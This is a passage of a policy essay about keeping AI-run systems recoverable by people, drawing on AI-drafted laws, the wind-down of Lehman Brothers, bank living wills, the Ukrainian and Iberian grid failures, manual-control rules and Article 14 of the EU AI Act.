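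In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced that it would use AI to write new laws and revise old ones. According to Akin's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025), a new Regulatory Intelligence Office would oversee the work. A database of laws, court judgments and government services would track how laws affect society, and the AI would then suggest changes to the laws. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster, according to Digital Watch's *AI to draft and amend UAE laws*.

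The government published a fuller plan in January 2026. UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) describes a live digital copy of the whole legal system, with links to enforcement and the courts. It would simulate the effects of laws on the economy and propose amendments. AI would assist legislators, and people would make the decision at "every critical point". Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime* adds that the plan puts coherence and clarity ahead of speed. These are good principles, but the announcement does not specify who would read each draft or how much time they would have.

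Lawyers and judges may have little time to get used to one version of the law before the next arrives, which was one of Rex's failures. Arab News' *UAE outlines approach to AI governance amid regulation debate* (2026) reports that the minister responsible, Maryam Al Hammadi, said the country had changed 90% of its laws in the previous four years. Most of those years came before the AI plan, so people can evidently rewrite a country's law very fast without much help from AI. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons expects the rules to change more often under the new system.

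In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation intended to draft safety regulations with Gemini, Google's AI model. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days, ready to send to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews agencies' rules for the White House. "We want good enough," he told colleagues. At a demonstration in December, a presenter said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. One employee took this to mean that staff would be left to proofread. According to a staff member, the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

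In the demonstration, Gemini produced what looked like a notice of a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it lacked the text of the regulation. Newer models would probably do better. A more lasting problem is that the department has been losing the people who could tell a good draft from a bad one. It had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. This loss of skill is a separate problem from complexity, but each makes the other harder to notice. A department with few experts may not realise that its rules have become difficult to follow.

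The presenter also dismissed most of a regulation's preamble as "word salad", which Gemini could easily supply. An agency uses the preamble to explain why it chose one rule over another. A judge interpreting the rule in ten years, or an official amending it, may have little other evidence of the agency's reasons. If officials choose a rule and an AI then writes plausible reasons for it, those reasons may have as little to do with the choice as the bird program's captions had with how it identified birds. A legibility requirement for AI-drafted law should therefore cover the reasons as well as the rules, and the officials who chose the rule should have to confirm the reasons.

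People could take over any of these laws now, because AI still drafts them in ordinary legal language and officials still decide whether to adopt them. If a steward's code became unreadable, the residents could repeal it and bring back the old one, with special rules for existing contracts and court judgments. Something similar happened in October 1990, when most West German federal law took effect in East Germany on the day the two countries united. West Germany already had judges, officials and lawyers who practised that law. To keep the same option open, the city's law schools would have to keep teaching the old code even though no court had applied it for thirty years.

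## Lehman Brothers and the rule that banks must be possible to wind down

The accountants who took over Lehman Brothers in London in September 2008 had one night to learn about the bank, whereas West German lawyers already knew the law that East Germany adopted.

Lehman was one of the four biggest investment banks in the United States. Its main European company traded shares, bonds and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or an interest rate). The company's directors contacted partners at the accounting firm PwC late on Saturday 13 September and met them on Sunday afternoon, still hoping somebody would buy the bank. Around midnight they learned that the parent company in New York would send no more cash. At 7.56 on Monday morning, a judge put the PwC partners in charge as administrators, specialists who run a failed company for its creditors.

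### A bank without a map

The administrators were skilled. One of them, Steven Pearson, told the High Court three weeks later that PwC had drawn its largest ever insolvency team from seventeen of its departments (*Witness Statement of Steven Anthony Pearson*, 2008). Many Lehman employees stayed to help, but the administrators needed particular members of Lehman's staff just to understand what the company had been trading, and rival banks were trying to hire those people away. The administrators were in much the same position as the second team in Naur's story about the compiler.

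PwC's *Joint Administrators' Proposals for Achieving the Purpose of Administration* (2008) reports that Lehman's British businesses used more than 2,000 computer applications, some of which ran in New York with support from programmers in India and Sweden. Even the system that controlled entry to the London headquarters ran in the United States. The company had over 1,500 accounts with more than 60 agents in over 60 countries, but no cash of its own, because the parent company had collected the group's money centrally. The administrators borrowed $100 million to pay salaries and other urgent bills.

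Lehman had also organised its staff by function and market rather than by legal company. The administrators were responsible for particular companies, so they had to work out which company each of about 5,000 people had been working for. They also had to reassess trades and debts company by company, according to PwC's *Lehman Brothers' Administration*. Lehman's managers had known how to run the group as a single business, which rarely required knowing which company owned what. A steward could likewise leave excellent instructions for running a grid that are of little help to people who need to take it apart.

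The company's failure also changed some of what the administrators inherited. The company had bought large amounts of shares to offset its risks on derivatives, so that gains on one would cancel losses on the other. After the failure, thousands of the other parties to those derivatives ended their contracts, leaving the company with shares that no longer offset anything. The market was very unstable and many exchanges had suspended the company, so the administrators had to arrange for other firms to sell on its behalf. Even a complete and accurate list of the company's shares on the Friday before it failed would not have shown that many of them would become large bets by the following week.

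Six weeks into the administration, the lead administrator, Tony Lomas, still did not know what assets the company had. According to Accountancy Age's *Lehmans job moving slower than expected*, 97 custodians around the world held securities for Lehman or its clients, and not all of them had reported back.

Other parts of the takeover went much faster. On 23 September the administrators announced a deal to sell the European share-trading and investment banking businesses to the Japanese bank Nomura, and some 2,400 staff moved with them. The British bank Barclays bought the main American brokerage within a week of the bankruptcy. The buyers could keep these businesses running because they took on the people who understood them and could keep using the same computers. The administrators then depended on Nomura and Barclays for systems they needed themselves. They did not finish moving their applications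 and data to an independent data centre until 2010, according to PwC's *Lehman Brothers Limited (in administration)*.

### Nine hundred thousand trades

The derivatives took longest to sort out. Lehman had 209 registered subsidiaries in 21 countries and more than 900,000 derivatives trades, according to *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* (Fleming and Sarkar). Nobody has established the exact number of trades. Reports by the Lehman estate, the body that wound up the American companies, put it at 906,000, 930,000 and 1,178,000.

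Ending the trades was easy. The standard contract treated the parent's bankruptcy as a default, which let the other side end the trades, and some contracts ended them automatically. By 13 November 2008, about 733,000 trades had ended. But the estate then had to agree with each trading partner on a list of their trades, value every trade, and negotiate a final payment. It did this contract by contract, and a single contract could cover thousands of trades.

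| Date | Contracts with an agreed list of trades | Contracts valued | Contracts finally settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2009 | 45% | 35% | 6% |
| September 2010 | 95% | 87% | 46% |
| March 2011 | 99% | 99% | 59% |
| December 2012 | – | – | 84% |

The estate therefore needed about two and a half years to find out what it had, but it succeeded, even though the trades could not be counted from the firm's own reports. By March 2011 it had valued nearly every contract, but two fifths were still unsettled. From then on the delay came mostly from disagreement. Market prices were little help in 2008 because hardly anyone was buying, so two honest experts could value the same trade very differently. The two sides of each trade also had opposite interests. A head of electricity trying to understand a grid would not face this kind of delay, because the work does not require agreement with an opposing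 party.

The problem was also concentrated among a few firms. In January 2011, thirty large counterparties accounted for 5% of the contracts but 85% of the trades. Regulators could have made the next failed bank much easier to wind down by simplifying the dealings among a few dozen banks.

### What the disorder cost

Early estimates suggested that Lehman's creditors would recover about 21% of $362 billion, a loss of roughly $286 billion. Most of that loss came from Lehman's heavy lending and investment in American property and had little to do with complexity. Even a perfectly organised bankruptcy would not have restored the value of those investments.

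The court's examiner, Anton Valukas, reported that filing so abruptly may have cost as much as $75 billion, or about a quarter of the expected loss. This included about 70% of derivatives receivables worth $48 billion, which Lehman could otherwise have unwound. Fleming and Sarkar also give an opposing view, that Lehman lost little on its derivatives because the other parties had overstated their claims, which the court later cut.

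In a 2019 post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, Erin Denison, Fleming and Sarkar estimated that the bankruptcy destroyed $46 billion to $63 billion in value. The higher figure consists of $6 billion in fees and expenses, $15 billion that creditors lost because they could not use their money during the proceedings, up to $19 billion in indirect costs such as lost business, and $23 billion that Lehman's clients lost when their relationships with its underwriters ended. The client losses would have occurred even if a perfectly simple bank had closed, and the indirect costs are hard to separate from the general distress of 2008. The remaining $21 billion in fees and delay is the part that most plausibly reflects disorder and complexity. It equals about 7% of the loss that creditors first expected, and some of it was unavoidable because any bankruptcy involves legal fees.

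The one benefit of the delay was that Lehman's assets had time to regain value. A month after the filing, the price of Lehman's bonds implied that creditors would recover 9% of what they were owed, according to *Creditor Recovery in Lehman's Bankruptcy* (Denison, Fleming and Sarkar, 2019). They eventually recovered a third or more, largely because of the rise in asset values.

The London company is a cleaner case, because it turned out to have enough money. Grant, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *LBIE Final Report October 2025*, report that its creditors received everything they were owed, with interest, and its clients got back more than £23 billion. Yet the administration lasted seventeen years, until the judge, Hildyard (2025), ended it in *Lehman Brothers International (Europe) (in administration) & Ors, Re*. The later years are weak evidence of how hard the company was to understand,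 because much of the work by then was litigation, including disputes over who should get the surplus. The first months mattered more for clients. Pearson describes trading partners who said that being kept out of their money was causing them severe harm. The administrators could not safely return anything in those months, because they did not know who else might have a claim to it.

Other Lehman companies are still being wound down. One was preparing its fifteenth payment to creditors in July 2026, according to PwC's *Lehman Brothers Holdings PLC* (2026).

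### Living wills

Lehman's managers planned very little for bankruptcy, partly because they feared that planning for it would help bring it about. They hired bankruptcy lawyers only five days before the filing. A law that requires every large bank to write a plan removes this difficulty, because investors then have no reason to be alarmed that a particular bank has one.

The Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010, requires the largest banking groups to file resolution plans, usually called living wills. The plans go to the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes charge of failed banks. The eight biggest American groups file every two years. Each plan must explain how the group could go through bankruptcy quickly, without extraordinary government support or serious harm to the financial system.

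The bank first identifies its most important legal companies, its main lines of business, and the operations that the wider economy could not easily do without. Its plan must then show which company carries out each operation, which staff and computer systems that company uses, where its funding comes from, and what else would stop if it failed. The bank must also work out how much capital and cash each important company would need during a bankruptcy, and describe how the bank would make decisions and get information out of its systems in time.

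So far this is a legibility requirement, and it covers almost exactly what the administrators in London had to reconstruct. Regulators' guidance to the largest banks adds a loose limit on complexity. Banks are supposed to keep their legal structure simple enough for an orderly failure, identify businesses they could sell separately, and write contracts that keep shared services running after one of their companies fails. There is no maximum number of subsidiaries, and a bank can keep a complicated structure if it persuades regulators that the structure would not hinder an orderly failure.

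Regulators also changed the derivatives contracts. Rules adopted in 2017 require the largest banks' contracts to include a pause, typically a day or two, before the other side can terminate because of the failure. That gives the authorities time to transfer the trades or rescue the company that holds them. The pause does not make the contracts easier to understand, but it should reduce the number that end before people have finished reading them.

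The Federal Reserve and the FDIC judge each plan. If both conclude that a plan is not credible or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy, they tell the bank what the plan's deficiencies are, and the bank has to file a new one. The agencies call less serious faults "shortcomings". A bank that does not correct the deficiencies may face higher capital requirements, stricter rules on holding cash, or limits on its growth and activities. If the bank still has not corrected them after two more years, the agencies can order it to sell parts of itself.

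The agencies have used some of these powers. In April 2016, they jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest banks: JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Bank of New York Mellon and State Street. All but Wells Fargo corrected their deficiencies by the autumn deadline. Its remaining deficiencies concerned its legal structure and the services its companies shared, two areas that had also caused a lot of trouble at Lehman. In December, the agencies barred Wells Fargo from setting up new international banking companies or buying any non-bank business. They accepted its revised plan the following April and lifted the restrictions.

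Banks have also become simpler, at least as measured by their number of legal entities. Linda Goldberg and April Meehl of the New York Fed found that large American banking groups generally had fewer entities in 2017 than in 2007, though the groups remained complex. Living wills may explain only part of the decline, since banks had other reasons to shrink after the crisis. The measure is also crude, because a bank can close a hundred dormant companies without making it any easier to separate shared computer systems like those that tied Lehman's London company to New York.

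### From descriptions to tests

In June 2024, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC found weaknesses in how Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase planned to unwind their derivatives. The banks had described how they would do it under conditions they had chosen, and they had difficulty redoing the analysis when examiners changed the assumptions. The FDIC considered Citigroup's weakness a deficiency, but the Federal Reserve did not, so it counted only as a shortcoming.

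This is a more informative test than reading a plan. Any competent bank can write a convincing account of one imaginary failure, but it needs working data and systems to redo the calculations for a failure that somebody else has invented. The Federal Reserve Board's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026) reports that all four banks had corrected their weaknesses, and that the agencies found no deficiencies or shortcomings in the latest plans of the eight largest American groups. None of the eight has had to use its plan, so nobody knows how well meeting the regulators' standards predicts an orderly failure.

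The FDIC has a second rule, which requires plans from large insured banks rather than from whole groups. It uses these plans when it takes over a failed bank, and it is reviewing where the two rules overlap, according to regreport.info's *Resolution planning requirements eased in 2025 will be proposed as permanent* (2025). In April 2025, the FDIC stopped asking for content that needed speculative analysis or was of little use, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC updates IDI resolution planning for large banks* (2026). In June 2026, it proposed raising the minimum size for banks that have to file from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion, which would release 16 of the 48 banks now covered, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026). The remaining banks would provide less than half as much information and file less often, reports Seay (2026). The FDIC has also excused every bank under this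 rule from filing in October 2026 and in 2027, according to KPMG.

The FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, objects to "lengthy narrative plans" and wants the information the agency would need to deal with a failure. The agency has also proposed to reward banks for showing that they can supply it. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, a bank would pay lower insurance premiums if it passed a test of its ability to fill a virtual data room, an online store of documents for potential buyers. It would get a second reduction for giving the FDIC temporary access to certain data and systems. Each reduction would be half a basis point, or 0.005%, so each would save a bank that pays premiums on $200 billion $10 million a year.

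Hill has a point about length. A 5,000-page plan may be no more useful to an outsider short of time than Lehman's 2,000 applications were. A timed test in which outsiders have to find and use the information would be better. But the two tests are voluntary and measure whether a buyer could access the bank's data, which is only part of taking over a bank. A bank can fill a data room on time and still have two subsidiaries that cannot operate without each other. If the FDIC cuts the written analysis of such links, it will need another way to find them before the bank fails.

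### The plan that Switzerland did not use

In March 2023, Switzerland could have used a plan of this kind on a very large bank, Credit Suisse. Clients had lost confidence in the bank after years of scandals and losses, and were rapidly withdrawing their money. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had prepared a resolution in which the authorities would cancel bonds or convert them into shares, so that investors would pay for new capital and the bank could stay open under new management. Instead, over the weekend of 18 and 19 March, the government arranged for UBS, a rival bank, to buy Credit Suisse.

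The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, told a newspaper a few days later that the emergency plan was legally possible but would have done considerable economic damage. Switzerland would have been the first country to wind up a bank of such global importance, and markets were already nervous about failures of American banks. She did not think it was the time to experiment. UBS was also available, and everyone understood what a takeover was. Even so, the state had to guarantee some of UBS's possible losses and back very large emergency loans.

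The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, reviewed the decision in October 2023 and concluded that the Swiss authorities could have carried out the resolution. But it identified obstacles, including legal difficulties with converting bonds held by American investors and the need for a public source of cash large enough to keep a reopened bank going. In December 2024, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry blamed mainly the bank's managers, but also criticised FINMA for relaxing capital requirements and the government for being slow to create such a source of cash.

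These obstacles had little to do with whether officials could understand Credit Suisse, and the plan seems to have been clear enough. The authorities worried about how everyone else would react to a procedure that nobody had tried on a bank of this size, and more documentation would not have reassured them much. The voters in the invented election could face the same difficulty. Even if the steward has built a simple fallback and described it perfectly, a city that has never run on it for a day will first use it in an emergency, and a cautious government will look for any alternative.

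The merger solved the problem, but no other Swiss bank is big enough to buy UBS if it fails too. Its balance sheet is now about twice the size of Switzerland's annual economic output. In June 2025, the government proposed that UBS should hold enough capital to cover the full value of its foreign subsidiaries, partly so that it could sell them in a crisis without leaving the parent bank short of capital. UBS has objected to the cost. In terms of the steward argument, the two sides disagree about who should pay to keep the parts separable.

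### Leaving a supplier

Since 17 January 2025, an EU regulation called the Digital Operational Resilience Act has also required banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial firms to plan for losing the companies that run their technology. A firm that relies on an outside technology supplier for a critical or important function must have a documented exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The plan has to identify an alternative and explain how the firm would move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house without interrupting its business. The contract must provide for a transition period in which the old supplier keeps providing the service.

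That is close to a handback rule. It assumes the supplier will still be there to help, as a well-intentioned steward would be, and it requires the customer to prepare before any dispute.

Firms also have to keep a register of their technology contracts, which has proved difficult. In a 2024 trial that the European supervisory authorities ran with about a thousand firms, only 6.5% of the registers passed every data check. Many of the others had only a few errors, and a firm can make a faulty entry and still know who its suppliers are. But a firm cannot plan its exit from a supplier missing from its register.

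In November 2025, the authorities named 19 suppliers as critical to European finance, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Oversight of these companies may make failures rarer, but it does not create alternatives. Each bank can have a sound plan to move from one cloud company to another, but if all of them had to move in the same month, the second company might not have enough computers or engineers. Firms test their plans separately, so the tests would not reveal this shortage.

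### Who was outside the bank

Lehman's administrators could borrow from an investment firm, sell to Nomura, hire Linklaters and ask the High Court for directions. In New York, the Federal Reserve lent Lehman's American brokerage between $20 billion and $28 billion a day for three days, until Barclays replaced it as lender. Clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers, closed out or transferred Lehman's standardised trades, and most of the customers involved lost nothing. None of these organisations needed to understand all of Lehman, and they had their own staff and money and could keep working after Lehman failed.

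Living wills consider one failure at a time and assume that other banks and the bankruptcy courts will be there to help. An AI steward that ran only one industry would also leave plenty of outside helpers. One that ran electricity, payments and the courts for a whole city would leave fewer, and one that ran most of civilisation might leave none. Nobody could then sell the grid to a neighbour who already knew how to operate one.

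The residents would have an advantage over Lehman's administrators, because a willing steward could give them ten years instead of a night, without stopping payments in the meantime. But somebody would still have to keep the accounts while people changed the system that normally kept them. Lehman's administrators could not at first use the big commercial banks, which might have seized the money to cover Lehman's debts, so the Bank of England set about opening more than sixty accounts for them. It could do this because it had its own ledgers and clerks. If the steward is going to run the city's central bank too, the residents should keep a second, small one that the steward does not run.

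## Power grids run by hand after their automation fails

A city would need a backup way to run its power grid if the automation failed. In December 2015, three Ukrainian electricity companies lost their automation and were able to run their grids by hand, although they had never planned to.

The companies were regional distributors, which carry power from the national grid to homes and businesses. At about half past three on the afternoon of 23 December, control-room staff watched their cursors move by themselves and open circuit breakers, the large switches that connect parts of a network. Their keyboards and mice had stopped working. Attackers using stolen passwords struck all three companies within half an hour. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from ICS-CERT, the US government's team for industrial control systems, reports that the attackers opened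 breakers at more than 50 substations and cut off about 225,000 customers. The US government now attributes the attack to the Russian state, according to CISA's public version of the alert.

The attackers also tried to prevent a quick recovery. They changed passwords, wiped computers, and corrupted the converters that carry commands from the control room to the substations. The manufacturer could not repair the converters, so the companies had to replace them. At one company, the attackers cut the internal telephone links to regional offices and substations.

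Crews drove to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual, and closed the breakers by hand. Every customer had power again within three to six hours, according to *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* by SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation. The company that serves the Kyiv region reconnected its 80,000 customers by 18.56.

Manual operation lasted far longer than the blackout. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) says that more than two months later the companies still could not operate their breakers remotely. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that the hardest-hit companies spent months in manual mode because they could not trust their networks.

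### Why the crews could do it

Behr and Sobczak (2016) explain in *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense* that the substations still had manual controls from Soviet times. The companies had added remote control to a grid that people could already operate by hand, and the attackers destroyed only the remote control.

The crews also had experience of manual operation. ICS-CERT found that this let the companies recover quickly, even though they had no plan for a control system being used against them. This is good evidence that practice matters, and it suggests that a written plan matters less than one might think.

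The crews' work was fairly simple. They had to find the open breakers and close them, but they did not have to balance supply and demand across the country, because the power stations and the national grid kept running. The attack hit only regional distribution, and SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) rates its effect on the national power system as low. SEL, which makes equipment for power grids, puts the total load lost at a little over 130 MW. Temperatures that day were far above the December average, which also helped.

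The grid could also run for long periods without its control computers. SANS's analyst had seen many distribution companies lose such computers without any customer losing power. Breakers stay as they are until something moves them, so electricity keeps flowing. Operating without the computers is riskier, but people still have time to think. The imaginary city's grid constantly adjusts itself, so people there might not have that time.

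American engineers doubted that their companies could do as well. ICS-CERT noted that American infrastructure generally relies more on automation. Its director, Marty Edwards, told E&E News that manual control is easier for a company with enough people in one small region than for one with equipment scattered across several states. Operators can understand a grid that spread out and still be unable to run it by hand.

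### Rebuilding the Iberian grid

The Ukrainian crews could reconnect their customers to a national grid that was still running. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost theirs.

A panel of experts convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its account of the facts that October. In the half hour before the blackout, operators noticed power swinging back and forth across the network. They calmed the swings, partly by connecting more lines and reducing exports to France, but these steps also raised the voltage in Spain. Soon after half past twelve, the voltage rose further, and generators began to disconnect automatically to protect their equipment. Some of them had been holding the voltage down, so each loss pushed it higher and made other generators disconnect. The Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed less than half a minute after the first large loss.

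Automatic systems cut off some customers to keep the power on for the rest, as designed, but this was not enough. A control-room operator could have done little in those seconds. The grid had already left its recoverable region, the conditions from which a fallback can still bring a system to safety.

The Spanish government's inquiry concluded that too little equipment was available to control the voltage, and that some power stations had not done their share to control it. Most Spanish wind and solar plants followed a fixed setting instead of responding to the local voltage. The power companies and the grid operator blamed each other.

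To restart a dead grid, operators begin with power stations that can start without outside electricity, often hydroelectric ones with a small generator or batteries. Such a station energises a nearby line, and operators connect a few customers so that the station has some demand to supply. They then add lines, other power stations and more customers in small steps, because too much demand at once can stall the generators, while a long line with hardly any demand can push the voltage up. This produces several islands of working grid, and operators have to match the frequency, voltage and timing of any two before joining them. Spain could also draw power from neighbouring countries to restart its grid.

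| Spanish time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12.33 | The Spanish and Portuguese grids collapse |
| 12.44 | A first line from France is live again |
| 13.04 | The link with Morocco is live again |
| By about 13.30 | Several Spanish hydroelectric stations have begun restarting on their own |
| 16.11 and 17.26 | Two Portuguese power stations succeed after failed attempts |
| 18.36 | A first line joins the two countries |
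| 00.22 | Portugal's transmission grid is complete |
| About 04.00 | Spain's transmission grid is complete |

For more than three and a half hours, Portugal had no power station running from which to rebuild its grid, and Spain, its only land neighbour, was also blacked out. A city whose neighbours all depended on the same AI steward would be in a similar position.

People decided the order of these steps, but they relied on automation throughout. Control rooms operated most of the large switches remotely, and automatic controls at the power stations kept the frequency steady between decisions. So the recovery is evidence that people can rebuild a very large grid with conventional automation that they understand. The city's head of electricity needs automation that she can understand and that still works after the steward has gone. She should not have to balance the grid second by second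 by hand, since people have never done that for a national grid.

The operators restored the grid in about 16 hours, but experts took months to establish why it had failed. So people can sometimes restore a system before they fully understand the failure, as long as they know how the system normally works. Afterwards, Spain's grid operator kept more gas-fired power stations running to steady the voltage while engineers worked on better voltage control. This extra safety margin raised costs for customers.

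### What a redesigned grid could lack

A grid that an AI had designed from scratch might have no switches that a person can work. The steward could replace mechanical breakers with electronic ones that open in a fraction of a millisecond, and it would see little reason to pay for manual switches as well. This is the easiest of the possible gaps to prevent, because a mandate could require a manual switch at every substation, and inspectors could check for them without understanding anything else about the grid.

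Spare capacity is more expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the city's demand peaks at 1,000 MW. Human operators want 15% more capacity than that, in case a power station fails or the forecast is wrong. The steward forecasts better and can shift demand within seconds, so it keeps only 3% and closes the surplus stations. When people take back control, they have 1,030 MW of capacity. To restore their usual margin, they must cut peak demand by about a tenth, to roughly 896 MW, until they can build more stations. They could raise prices at busy times or ask factories to close on the coldest evenings. A thin margin alone would make life worse for a few years but wouldn't prevent people from taking over.

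The number of devices could be a greater obstacle. Crews in Ukraine had about 50 substations to visit. If the steward balances the city's grid with a million batteries, boilers and cars, and a person needs two minutes to check and adjust each one, a thousand people working without a break would need about 33 hours to adjust them all. By then the weather and demand would have changed.

Operators would not have to control each device separately if every battery carried a simple built-in rule, such as charging when the grid's frequency is high and discharging when it is low. Engineers already use rules like this, which need no messages from a central computer. The grid would waste some of the batteries' capacity, but a few dozen people could supervise it. Before leaving, the steward would have to install the rule and prove that a million devices following it at once would not set off swings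 like those in Spain.

The success in Ukraine is therefore only limited evidence about the city. The automation in Ukraine, like the AI that tuned the petrochemical column, was added to a system people had designed. If a steward rebuilds the grid around its own abilities, crews may arrive at a substation and find nothing they can usefully switch.

### A law on manual controls

The attack in Ukraine strengthened an argument that some American engineers were already making. In a 2015 paper quoted by E&E News, Michael Assante, Tim Roxey and Andy Bochman pointed out that hundreds of digital devices had been added around every major piece of grid equipment. They wanted more people and non-programmable controls in the most important parts of the grid. One of them remembered a worker called Fred, who slept at the substation and changed settings when someone told him to.

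Cris Thomas, a security specialist, told E&E News that pursuing manual control at the expense of better digital defences was a step backward, and that companies could write more secure software and patch it faster. Better software might keep hackers out, but it doesn't help when a grid's owner deliberately switches off the automation, as a handback would involve.

In 2016, Senator Jim Risch co-sponsored a bill to spend $11.5 million on testing how well analogue and other non-digital controls withstood remote attacks. The national laboratories would run the tests and report in two years. Congress passed a version of the bill in December 2019 as part of the annual defence act. The law set up a two-year pilot programme in the laboratories and a working group to help write a national strategy.

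The Department of Energy published that strategy in June 2022. It promotes "cyber-informed engineering", in which engineers ask at the design stage what an attacker could do with each digital function, and then limit the damage by physical means. For example, they might fit a mechanical valve that opens at a dangerous pressure whatever the computer commands. Under this approach, engineers also leave out digital functions that a system doesn't need, and plan for running it in a reduced state when its computers fail.

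These principles would help people take back control, and simplifying designs is close to setting a limit on complexity. But the strategy is voluntary. It encourages universities to teach the approach and manufacturers to adopt it, but doesn't require any electricity company to keep a manual switch. A law prompted by the success of hand-operated breakers led mainly to advice on design. That may be reasonable for a country with thousands of utilities and very different networks, but a city with a single steward could write a much stricter rule.

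### Three days without AI

A stricter proposal would have institutions demonstrate that they can run for 72 hours without AI. It was written with chemical plants and hospitals in mind, but it would also suit a grid. An institution would decide in advance what triggers the switch to manual control, such as corrupted data, erratic control or an operator's suspicion that something is wrong. The operator at the console could declare an emergency without waiting for the AI team. Observers would record how long people took to stabilise the system, how many errors they made, and how many staff had ever taken part in such a drill. Afterwards, the institution would bring the AI back only to give advice, while people kept control and compared that advice with their own decisions.

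American regulators had noticed the need for something similar. According to E&E News, a January 2016 review of nine utilities found that all had detailed plans for recovering from a widespread blackout. The reviewers still recommended 102 pages of improvements, partly to make sure the plans would work in practice.

The direct cost of an annual 72-hour test looks small. Seventy-two hours is 0.8% of a year, so an institution that loses a tenth of its output while running by hand would lose less than 0.1% of its yearly output. Staff cost more, because keeping one person at each of 50 substations around the clock takes about 210 people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and illness. Employing them only for the test would be an expensive way to get three days' work, so the institution would need to give them other useful jobs for the rest of the year. The Ukrainian companies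 already had such staff because they still needed them year-round.

The test itself could also cause a blackout. A sensible operator would start with one district, keep the AI ready to resume control, and leave hospitals out until the first few trials had gone well, though each precaution would also make the test easier to pass.

A three-day trial is long enough to find out whether people can still operate a system, but probably too short to find out whether they can repair it. If faults that the staff cannot understand occur at random, on average once every T days, the chance that a trial of t days includes at least one is 1 − e^(−t/T).

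| Average time between such faults | 3-day trial | 30-day trial | 60-day trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week | 35% | 99% | over 99% |
| A month | 10% | 63% | 86% |
| A year | 1% | 8% | 15% |

A grid that develops an unfixable fault once a month would show no such fault in nine out of ten 72-hour trials. The Ukrainian companies' two months in manual mode were a much harder test, and the companies had not chosen when it would begin.

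Changes to the system are even easier to miss, since almost any change and most maintenance can wait three days. The AI may also have left the batteries full and all repairs finished the evening before.

Examiners could learn far more from a short test if they set problems for the staff instead of waiting for faults to occur. They could disable a transformer and ask the staff to work around it with a different model of transformer, or have them connect a new housing estate and predict the effect on the voltage in the next district. They could choose the week without warning, preferably in January. These tasks would require the staff to show some of what Naur called the theory of the system. A grid that passed would still need longer trials occasionally, because examiners can set only the problems they have thought of.

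### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include AI used as a safety component in running electricity, gas, water, heating and road traffic. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what they can and cannot do, notice when they behave abnormally, and interpret their output correctly. The overseers must also be able to ignore or reverse a system's decisions, and to halt it in a safe state with a button or a similar procedure.

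In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) work out how much human involvement different infrastructure tasks need. They would let machines balance a grid within milliseconds, because people are physically too slow, and have people supervise steady operation and step in if necessary. When service is being restored after a failure, they want a person to approve each important action before the AI carries it out. In a crisis, they want people to set the goals and limits.

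This division is sensible while the AI is working, but an engineer who approves each step of a restart may be unable to work out the next one herself. Sharma and Pursiainen also call for simulations, exercises and operating experience, which would make her approval better informed.

Article 14 does not require that people be able to run the service after they stop the AI. A company could comply fully by providing a button that safely shuts down the AI, even if doing so cuts off the city's power. The omission is understandable because the article mainly regulates the developers who supply AI systems, and they cannot keep someone else's substations staffed.

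Other European rules fill part of the gap. Since 2017, grid operators have had to keep plans for restoring their networks. Power stations that provide emergency restarts must test that ability at least every three years, and the telephone systems used during a restart need backup power for at least 24 hours. These rules rely on operators understanding the grid they are restoring, as they have so far.

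Article 14 also requires overseers to understand only the AI system, not the grid it has built. An AI that redesigned the grid but never operated it might not count as a safety component. A handback rule for electricity would have to apply to the company that runs the grid as well as to the AI's developer, much as European law already requires banks to plan how they would leave their technology suppliers. The rule could require the company to show, before it connects a redesigned part of the network, that its own engineers can run, repair and alter that part with the AI switched off.

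## Aircraft no pilot can fly unaided, and simple backup controllers

Engineers who understand a machine may still be unable to run it with its computers switched off. The X-29 was an experimental jet with forward-swept wings. Grumman built two for the US military, and they flew from 1984 to 1992. The designers could write down the equations for how the jet moved, but no pilot could fly it without computers.

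### Balancing a one-foot stick

If a gust lifts the nose of a conventional aircraft, the change in lift pushes the nose back down. On the X-29, the lift acted ahead of the centre of gravity, so when the nose rose, the extra lift raised it further. The designers made the aircraft unstable on purpose to avoid the drag that a conventional tail creates when it pushes down to keep an aircraft balanced.

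NASA's *X-29 Advanced Technology Demonstrator Aircraft* (2021) calls the X-29's design "highly unstable". The flight computers sensed the aircraft's speed and attitude and adjusted its control surfaces with up to 40 commands a second.

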